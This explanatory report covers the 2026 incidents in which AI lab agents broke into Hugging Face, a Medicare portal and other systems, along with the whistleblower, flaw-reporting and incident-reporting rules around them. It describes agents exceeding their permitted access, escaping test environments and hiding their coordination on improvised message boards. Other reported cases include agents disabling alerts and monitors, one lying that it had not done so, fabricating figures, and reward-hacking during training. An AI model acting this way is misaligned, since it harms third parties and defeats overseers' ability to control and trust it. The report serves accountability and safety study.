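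The company could also sue. American researchers face a further risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, which punishes people who access a computer without authorisation. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. It defined this as testing solely to find or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to make people safer. But the policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover someone who shows that a hiring tool favours men, because such bias isn't really a security flaw.

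Longpre and colleagues therefore asked companies for two promises. A company offering a legal safe harbour would not take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure rules. With a technical safe harbour, it would also not suspend their accounts for the testing. Longpre and colleagues extend the Justice Department's definition to any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids, so the hiring tool would count.

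Their evidence that fear holds research back comes from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, who all stand to gain from a safe harbour. They say researchers might choose milder tests, delay their work or share results only with close contacts. This is plausible, but nobody can count how many studies researchers didn't start because of fear.

### What happens to a flaw report

When someone finds a flaw in ordinary software, they report it to an address the company has published. Staff check that the flaw is real and covered by the company's policy, then repair it, and the company and the finder agree on when to make it public. Some companies pay for valid reports through a "bug bounty".

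Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for such policies at 264 AI companies. They found no public reporting channel at 96 of them (36%). About 40% paid for reports, 16% accepted them without paying, and the rest gave little more than a contact address. Only 48 companies mentioned flaws specific to AI, and they often did so to exclude them:

| Kind of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
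|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions that the model then follows) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Eight companies excluded flaws that had no demonstrable impact on security, and seven excluded behaviour they considered normal for a model. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing every jailbreak may be "completely infeasible". These exclusions are sensible for a security team, which can't patch every false sentence. However, Piao and colleagues found that most public AI incidents concern content, so companies are least likely to accept reports of the kind of flaw that most often reaches the news. The wrong dose that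 the pharmacy chatbot gave a woman was a hallucination, which is a flaw of this kind.

People may still be able to report an excluded flaw through another channel. Google, for instance, runs a separate one for abuse risks. Companies may also handle reports better or worse than their policies promise.

Protection for people who find flaws has spread since Longpre and colleagues wrote, but unevenly. Some form of safe harbour appears in 67% of the policies that mention AI flaws and 18% of the others, or about a fifth of all 264 companies. Safe harbour normally covers only the testing that the policy allows, so a researcher who looks for an excluded flaw may have no protection.

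A report also has to reach the other companies whose systems have the same flaw. If a customer reports a failure to a pharmacy chain, the chain has to tell the model's developer, the developer has to tell other businesses that use the model, and somebody should tell rival developers whose models may share the weakness. Piao and colleagues cite calls for "supply-chain relays" to pass reports along. Without one, whoever finds the flaw has to write to each company. One research team did so after discovering that a single invisible character could disrupt several companies' language systems. The team received little response, and most of the providers did not fix the flaw at the time.

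### What OpenAI asked departing employees to sign

Employees can see things that no outside test would reveal, but they have more to lose. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe the choice that Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, faced in 2024. He could sign an agreement never to criticise the company, or risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. He refused to sign.

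OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A May 2024 company memo ended its practice of making departing employees choose between keeping their vested equity and being free to criticize the company, according to InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections*. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, welcomed the change but said staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages". In June, he and other current and former AI company employees signed an open letter asking for anonymous reporting channels and a promise not to retaliate. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes and other violations, but much of what worried them was legal.

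A month later, insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require them to get permission before reporting to a regulator. OpenAI said it had never tried to prevent such reports, and published a whistleblowing policy that October. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticizes the policy for sending reports through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend OpenAI against whatever the reports revealed.

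### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026, replaced some of these voluntary promises with legal duties. It also requires developers to report certain incidents to the state. The employment section, as published by FindLaw, bars a developer from silencing or punishing "covered employees" who report a concern if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the state's rules for advanced AI.

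The law's definitions, also on FindLaw, narrow this protection. It covers only employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people, so an employee who had protested about that account could hardly have relied on this part of the law.

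The employee can report to California's attorney general (including through a state hotline), a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or a covered colleague who can investigate the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside safety groups. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors who are not accused in them.

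Other employees must rely mainly on an older California law that protects reports of legal violations, including violations of SB 53. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, all of them can probably use the anonymous channel for such reports, but not to report catastrophic risks in general. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reports that the final text of SB 53 leaves out many job roles and that early drafts were broader.

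The most useful part of SB 53 may be its rule on proof. An employee who sues must first show that her report probably contributed to her punishment. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. The rule matters because companies rarely say they fired someone for making a report. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company cited sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and said the firing was unrelated to her objections. Sayidali and colleagues note that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation. SB 53 would make that easier, but only for reports it protects, and concerns about child safety would probably not qualify as a catastrophic risk.

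A federal bill would go further by covering contractors and former employees, but it was still pending in early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

### The three researchers OpenAI fired

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October 2026. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that OpenAI had allowed to examine its records of the attack.

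After a news site published details of how its model Astra worked, OpenAI looked for the leak and suspected that the three researchers had passed secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist. Its security staff asked to see their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the site. The three deny giving OpenAI's secrets to any outsider, and Balesni says the company had authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt.

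OpenAI says it fired employees for breaking "clear policies on handling sensitive information" more than once and in ways that went beyond their work with outside evaluators. A research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", in a memo quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company that suspects someone leaked its most valuable designs has good reason to investigate, and working on safety doesn't entitle anyone to share them. But the three say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. OpenAI could do that without making any secrets public, and they could then respond to a specific charge.

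Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear would make sense even if OpenAI had good grounds for the firings, because employees who don't know which conversation led to his firing can't tell which ones are safe. SB 53 may not protect them. Warning a manager about a catastrophic danger may count as a protected report, but messaging Greenblatt would not.

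Protecting employees from retaliation doesn't ensure that companies act on their warnings. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a letter from twenty House Democrats to Sam Altman about the firings. The letter, citing the *New York Times*, says that two employees told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, executives heard the warning and overruled it.

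### The subpoenas of 2025

In early August 2025, OpenAI served separate subpoenas on Encode, a small nonprofit campaigning for SB 53, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, according to Krietzberg (2025) in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*. A sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's door as he and his wife sat down to dinner.

The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's legal fight with Elon Musk, in which Encode had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, OpenAI sought documents about any part Musk had played in founding Encode and any communications with him or Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin said no such documents existed.

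OpenAI's Jason Kwon said the company wanted to know whether its critics had ties to competitors. He said it was standard procedure for a sheriff to deliver OpenAI's subpoenas, and that the company had not opposed SB 53 but only commented on how it fitted with other standards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

Other groups received subpoenas too. Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*, a summary of press reports, counts at least seven, six of which had taken no part in the Musk case. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, as saying he would happily have told OpenAI that Musk didn't fund him, but the company in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional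 office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring. He also said that insurers had refused to cover the group because of news about the subpoena, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*.

Kwon gave a fair reason for asking Encode about Musk, since Encode had chosen to support Musk in court. That reason doesn't explain why OpenAI would need to know which reporters Johnston had talked to. A group with three employees can ask a judge to narrow an excessive subpoena, but it has to pay a lawyer to do so.

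These groups were mostly arguing about OpenAI's corporate structure and legislation rather than reporting a particular failure, but the subpoenas could still affect people who do report failures. An employee who has seen something alarming may turn to a group like Johnston's, and will be less likely to if OpenAI can demand the names of former employees who spoke to the group.

### Keeping secrets without silencing people

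Some confidentiality protects the public, because a working jailbreak is as useful to a criminal as to a researcher. Someone who finds a flaw that exposes users' conversations may also be tempted to copy them as proof. Reports can be wrong, and executives worry about staff releasing trade secrets "under the guise of whistleblowing", as Transformer puts it.

Limits on what people reveal, and when, could address most of these risks without punishing anyone for reporting. A researcher can give the company a fixed period to repair a flaw before publishing, and leave out the working prompt if the flaw can't be repaired. She can show that other users' data is exposed without keeping any of it. To stop criminals from posing as researchers, Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let trusted universities or nonprofits decide whose accounts to protect. Companies could at least offer a transparent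 appeals process to anyone they suspend.

SB 53 deals with false reports by protecting only people who have reasonable cause for what they say, and by directing them to officials and managers who can check their claims before they become public. Officials can do this only if they understand AI. California's attorney general has said his office is hiring an AI expert, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*.

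Trade secrets are harder to protect when an investigator may need to see them. Anthropic tells its employees that they should share information with METR, an outside evaluator, except in listed categories such as its model designs. Staff at least know the rule before they speak, and Korbak wants the same for everyone who deals with outside evaluators.

OpenAI accepted another useful limit in November 2026, when it agreed to let Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, assess its models from inside the company. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. thezvi describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

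The same agreement is much less helpful to an employee who wants to report something quietly. If Apollo is approached by someone OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people, but an employee who fears retaliation won't want her name on that request. The rule seems stricter than secrecy requires. Apollo already can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, so OpenAI could let Apollo listen first and settle what it may publish afterwards.

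## How did AI laboratories respond when their agents broke into outside systems in 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skill. They collected login credentials and copied some internal data and four private code repositories. OpenAI later found that its agents had entered other organisations' systems too, and Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged incidents of their own. OpenAI has published far more about its failures than the other three, so its response is the easiest to check and criticise.

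### Hugging Face disclosed first

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days after it ended and before the company knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack, but that the company could not tell which model powered it.

The company admitted that the attacker had got in through flaws in its own software. It said it had fixed them, replaced the stolen credentials and changed its alerts so that serious ones would reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had done much of their work over a weekend. The company also said it was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data.

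Hugging Face's short post described a cause, a repair and an open question. Being candid is easier for a victim, but Hugging Face also had customers who could have blamed it for the flaws.

Hugging Face's investigators tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The providers' safety filters blocked their requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to a programme that lets approved security teams use its models for defence. That may have helped Hugging Face, but the same filters could block investigators at the next company that agents attack.

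### From the alert to the admission

OpenAI first responded to the news by contacting Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data, according to a technical report OpenAI published in August.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security monitor at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving internal credentials. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of machines in OpenAI's own research systems.

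The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and they warned Hugging Face. The company had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July.

OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, but OpenAI did not realise it for nine days. After the alert, it acted quickly, telling Hugging Face within about a day and the public a day later.

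OpenAI (2026) titled its announcement *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. The title did not mention that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI was much more direct in the text, where it said that its models had driven the attack, named one of them (GPT-5.6 Sol) and credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems.

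However, OpenAI also used its response for public relations, describing its test environment as "highly isolated" and encouraging other security teams to apply for access to its models. The claim about isolation looks worse in hindsight, and California's attorney general now alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs while assuring the public that it tested under strict controls, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

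Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). He had some reason to be polite, since his company was still receiving that help, but he would be unlikely to have supplied a friendly quotation for the announcement if he had felt misled.

### Five weeks of partial accounts

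Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that executives elsewhere in the AI industry were demanding more detail than the announcement had given. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. Its president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions, saying the company was still investigating.

By the end of July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page account of the attack. OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its announcement (Fortune, 2026).

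In the bullet points, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used leaked credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more accounts during other tests. It also clarified that the unnamed "pre-release" model in its announcement was a research prototype it had never meant to release. On 28 July, it said it had deactivated and encrypted this model. The August report shows that staff shut down another version from the same family a day later.

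On 5 August, OpenAI staff revealed at Black Hat, a security conference, that the agents' unauthorised activity had begun in May. They also showed messages that the agents had left for one another.

The public did not learn until 26 August that OpenAI had missed several warnings. Some of its staff had seen signs of trouble in May. Investigators usually learn the facts of a break-in gradually, so they may not have found this out until later, and OpenAI had labelled its first findings preliminary.

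### What OpenAI conceded on 26 August

OpenAI published its technical report together with a shorter post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Between them, they set out these missed chances to stop the agents:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop.
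- On 5 July, after an internal service had crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the service, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI says the leaders handling the July crash did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. People elsewhere in the company had seen something those leaders needed to know.

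OpenAI also conceded that it had not run its best monitors on the tests in which the agents attacked Hugging Face. It already used this software on many training runs and most internal coding work. The software reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour, a method called chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

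That may well be true, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring after studying this incident closely, and a monitor that detects the last failure may do worse on a new one. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June the people who received one let the test continue.

The most valuable part of the report is about why the agents behaved as they did. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to try something that was not allowed.

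Training had made this worse. OpenAI found cases where a model had been rewarded after accessing tools or files it was not supposed to use, and this kind of probing became more common during one training run. Outsiders could not have discovered this by examining Hugging Face's servers. This finding is also the most useful to other developers, who may be rewarding the same behaviour without knowing it.

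### "Could" and "should"

The two documents differ in a way that could matter legally. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the shorter post it wrote that they "should have". The post comes closer to admitting fault, since the report's wording means only that a faster response was possible. OpenAI may not have intended the difference, but both documents appeared in the same week that Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

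The technical report also says that outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, had been "retained to assist counsel". OpenAI could cite this arrangement, as Capital One did, to try to keep the investigators' written findings from an opponent in court. OpenAI says that CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings, but readers have only OpenAI's word for what CrowdStrike confirmed and what, if anything, it questioned.

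OpenAI did publish a long account of its own, though, and METR and Redwood Research published their conclusions separately.

### What was missing from the report

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents. The test comes with standard prompts that a company can use unchanged or adapt. Without the wording, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI told the agents to stay within limits, or how strongly it pushed them to succeed. OpenAI did not respond to her question about the prompt.

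She also found the report much less technical than Hugging Face's, which included lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's report had no code and none of the messages shown at Black Hat. This criticism is a little unfair to OpenAI as a whole, because its shorter post quoted many of the agents' messages and some of their reasoning.

The report is weakest on management. OpenAI did not explain why on-call staff thought the June test could safely continue, or what the team that saw the message board in May did with the information. The company said that the report focused on technical lessons and that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. A root-cause investigation would have to answer these questions, because better software would not have helped if staff were under pressure to keep the tests running. The House Democrats' letter about the three fired researchers,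 which cites the *New York Times*, suggests that staff were under such pressure.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI listed many measures in the technical report under the heading "Changes made", but it described several of them as things it was still developing. The main ones stood as follows on 26 August:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Shut down the hacking test and the model behind most of the attack | Done |
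| Pause reinforcement learning (training by reward) on new models meant for release | Done; the largest planned run was still on hold |
| Monitor the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests | Required |
| Pause the activity behind a severe alert if staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false | Expected of staff |
| Stop a test automatically if nobody answers an alert | In development |
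| Set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can restart it | In preparation |

The training pause delayed OpenAI's own research while competitors could carry on. However, it lasted only two weeks, according to the company's later post *Path to Astra* (2026), and OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, two days after publishing the report.

The 30-minute rule is the easiest change to judge because it sets a specific time limit. On 19 July, the agents read the 956 secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the alert. If the rule had been in force and staff had treated the alert as severe, they would have paused the tests about two hours before that. However, the 30 minutes start when staff receive the page. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting the activity, so agents could have about an hour in total before the tests are paused.

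On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got out of its restricted environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, California's complaint says that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If that is right and the alert counted as severe, OpenAI missed its own time limit by a wide margin less than a month after announcing it.

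OpenAI then stopped the run and said it would pause all other tool-using work with its most capable models, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This was much broader than the August pause, which suggests that OpenAI no longer considered the August safeguards sufficient.

### The German wiki and the incident log

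In early September, researchers and journalists revealed that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board. OpenAI's leaders had known about this for weeks but had not disclosed it while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A spokesperson denied that the company's lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

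OpenAI replied that it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" to discuss in publications, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Misalignment here means that a model acts against the intentions or limits set by its developer or user. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident instead, because the attack harmed another company's security. The wiki activity had looked to OpenAI like more of the behaviour it had already described in its research, as SiliconANGLE also explains.

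The distinction is reasonable for behaviour that stays inside a laboratory. It works badly once agents write on somebody else's website, because the site's owner needs to know about the behaviour regardless of which OpenAI department is interested in it.

On 16 September, OpenAI began a public log of misalignment incidents. Any employee can now flag a case for review, and an employee who disagrees with a decision not to publish can take it to senior leaders. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe the targets:

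| Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready to disclose | 6 business days |
| Needs a minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Needs a larger investigation, usually because it is complex and involves third parties | Longer |

Cases involving other organisations can thus take longest to reach the public. Some delay is justified, since publishing the details of a flaw before its owner has repaired it would help attackers. OpenAI says it may issue an early notice while it investigates. But people outside OpenAI have the most at stake in these cases, and the targets for publication don't specify when OpenAI will contact the victim.

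OpenAI's log opened with six cases. In one, OpenAI found notes in 27 summaries where an unreleased model told itself to ignore its developers' instructions. In another, a model searched for other people's leaked access keys, failed to find the earnings figures it needed, and made them up. Forlini (2026) wrote in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that none of the six seemed as serious as the Hugging Face attack. She also noted that the log is voluntary, so OpenAI can still leave cases out.

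OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". That description is fair, and the log is a substantial improvement over waiting for a researcher or reporter to discover the next incident.

### A growing count and some late discoveries

By mid-October the log held 19 incidents, according to the Romanian news site Financiarul, which cites *Fortune*. Four new entries described events from June, and OpenAI did not discover three of them until August or September. In one, an agent found details of someone's cryptocurrency wallet online and used the wallet to buy something it needed for its task. The agent guessed in its written reasoning that the owner had abandoned the money.

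OpenAI classed two of the four incidents as critical. In one, an agent that was supposed to look for public information entered an organisation's internal system, changed it, and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data. In the other, an agent took 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that had initially blocked its request. Another AI model grading the agent's work marked some of the answers correct without consistently flagging how the agent had got them.

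The rising count could mean that OpenAI's agents misbehaved more often, or that its staff searched harder. The late discoveries suggest a harder search, because OpenAI reviewed the records of millions of earlier runs after the Hugging Face attack and was bound to find old cases. A company that never searched would record fewer incidents but know less about how safe its systems were.

But a log's usefulness depends on the rule for which incidents it includes. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI has made public only about a third of the losses of control it acknowledged to the state. If that is right, outsiders can't use the log to work out how often OpenAI's agents go wrong.

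### Further incidents after the fixes

On 20 October, OpenAI reported two incidents involving monitoring, its main remedy. On 3 October, an agent repairing a testing system switched off safety alerts for the security team. It had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app and took this as permission to disable the alerts. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer it had not, according to CNA. OpenAI had also seen several cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off.

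A rule that requires monitoring gives much less protection if the agent can turn the monitor off. OpenAI said it did not know whether the agents had followed instructions too eagerly or had a tendency to evade monitoring, and that it had no "satisfying explanation". This answer is more useful than a confident guess because other developers can learn from it that the problem is still open.

OpenAI also published the October incidents faster, 12 and 10 weekdays after they happened, whereas the June cases had taken months. Both would meet its 12-day target even if it counted from the day of the incident. This is early evidence that the log and the extra monitoring have shortened the delay, at least for incidents inside the company.

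On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI suspected that the way it had trained models to resist malicious instructions was the cause, but said it was uncertain.

### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI took much longer to deal with an intrusion into Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, than with the Hugging Face attack. One of its agents gained access to a Medicare portal in June. OpenAI discovered this in August, notified the Australian government on 10 September and apologised on 6 October.

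Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, described the case in a speech that Financiarul also covers. The agent's legitimate task was to research public spending on medicines, but it went on to pursue data it had no permission to use. Narayan said the Australian government knew of no access to personal medical records and had found no evidence of a wider compromise.

OpenAI thus notified the government 10 to 15 weeks after the access. Most of that delay occurred because OpenAI didn't know about the access, which better monitoring might have prevented. But OpenAI also took at least ten days to notify the government after discovering the access, whereas it contacted Hugging Face on the day it found that company's credentials.

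OpenAI may have needed the time to establish what the agent had done. In early September it said it was still notifying parties that its models had affected "in less significant ways", so staff were probably working through a list. But a short warning would have let the Australian government check its own records while OpenAI finished its inquiry. The government also had to make sure nobody else could get in the same way, and it could not start until it knew about the breach.

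Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on its systems when OpenAI called, so OpenAI had little to gain from waiting. Two cases can't show that publicity made the difference, but they are a reason to judge a company by how it treats victims who don't yet know they were attacked.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during security tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured, and that one of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

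Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted hacking tests run with outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI, it accepted some delay to its own work.

Meta also said during the summer that its models had hacked real systems in pre-release tests, and attributed the incident to a misconfiguration by its testing partner. Google confirmed an incident only after a newspaper reported it.

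| Case | Who disclosed first | Delay from event to victim notice | Cause stated | Outside review | Change in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 9 days; the victim already knew of the attack | Training that rewarded cheating, unsolved tasks, missing monitors, slow escalation | METR and Redwood Research; CrowdStrike advised | Training pauses, required monitoring, 30-minute rule, incident log |
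| OpenAI: Medicare | Unknown | 10 to 15 weeks | Agent went beyond its permission; deeper cause unknown | Unknown | Unknown beyond OpenAI's general changes |
| Anthropic: three organisations | Anthropic | Unknown | Misconfigured tests | Unknown | Halted outside hacking tests, paused riskier training |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Misconfiguration by its testing partner | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google | A newspaper | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

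The first row is full because OpenAI published a lot and reporters and officials examined it closely. The unknowns in the lower rows are not evidence that the other companies had milder failures or handled them better. Ranking companies by their number of known faults would favor those that said least.

Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing its incidents itself, although it did so after OpenAI's admission had led people to ask whether other laboratories had the same problem. The public learned much less from Google's confirmation, since somebody else had already revealed the incident.

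Misconfiguration can plausibly explain how an agent reached the internet, but not why it attacked a real organisation once it got there. Anthropic's decision to pause some training suggests that it was also looking at the agent's behaviour. Meta blamed a partner, which leaves open what Meta checked before it handed over a model that could hack. Even if the partner made the mistake, Meta has the same duty to check its own model as the developer in the pharmacy example.

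Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic security controls could have prevented a good number of these incidents, which fits poorly with OpenAI's description of the Hugging Face attack as "unprecedented". Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told them that both explanations were partly right. He said the models had improved faster than OpenAI expected, but there were also things the company could change internally.

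## When must a company report an AI failure, and to whom?

OpenAI keeps its incident log voluntarily. California, New York and the European Union require AI developers to report some failures to an authority, but the two states define those failures so narrowly that the attack on Hugging Face may not count. These safety rules are separate from the rules on what listed companies must tell investors.

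### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53, the Californian law that also protects some whistleblowers, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), they must report any "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

1. Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
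2. A catastrophic risk (as in the whistleblower rules, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage) materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

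The list leaves out a lot. If a spy copied the weights of even the most capable model, the developer would have to report the theft only if somebody got hurt. A developer also would not have to report the pharmacy chatbot's wrong dose, because the model gave a bad answer without anyone losing control of it.

A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The 15-day report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. A company could meet these requirements in a few sentences without giving a cause or promising a repair.

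The public can also report incidents, but the office only has to review the developers' reports. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Each year from 2027, the office must send the legislature and governor an anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

Only the attorney general can sue a developer for failing to report, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers must still report, but they face no fine under that clause.

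### New York's shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it gives developers 72 hours to report, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The limit is 24 hours for imminent risks to life, according to the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. They must contain the same four items that California requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

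The 72-hour deadline may be less strict than it sounds. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes a description of the law, written before the final amendment, in which the 72 hours begin once the company has determined that a critical safety incident occurred. Under that reading, a company that took three weeks to decide whether its model "deceived" anyone would still have 72 hours after that to report it.

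New York also narrowed its definition. An earlier version listed the theft or escape of model weights and the "critical failure of technical or administrative controls", according to the National Law Review. The final law uses California's four categories, as does a law in Illinois, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI. The attack on Hugging Face, which began when agents got out of their test environment, would fit the earlier definition much more easily than the final one.

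### The EU's broader definition

The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of harm. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This class normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These providers must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate.

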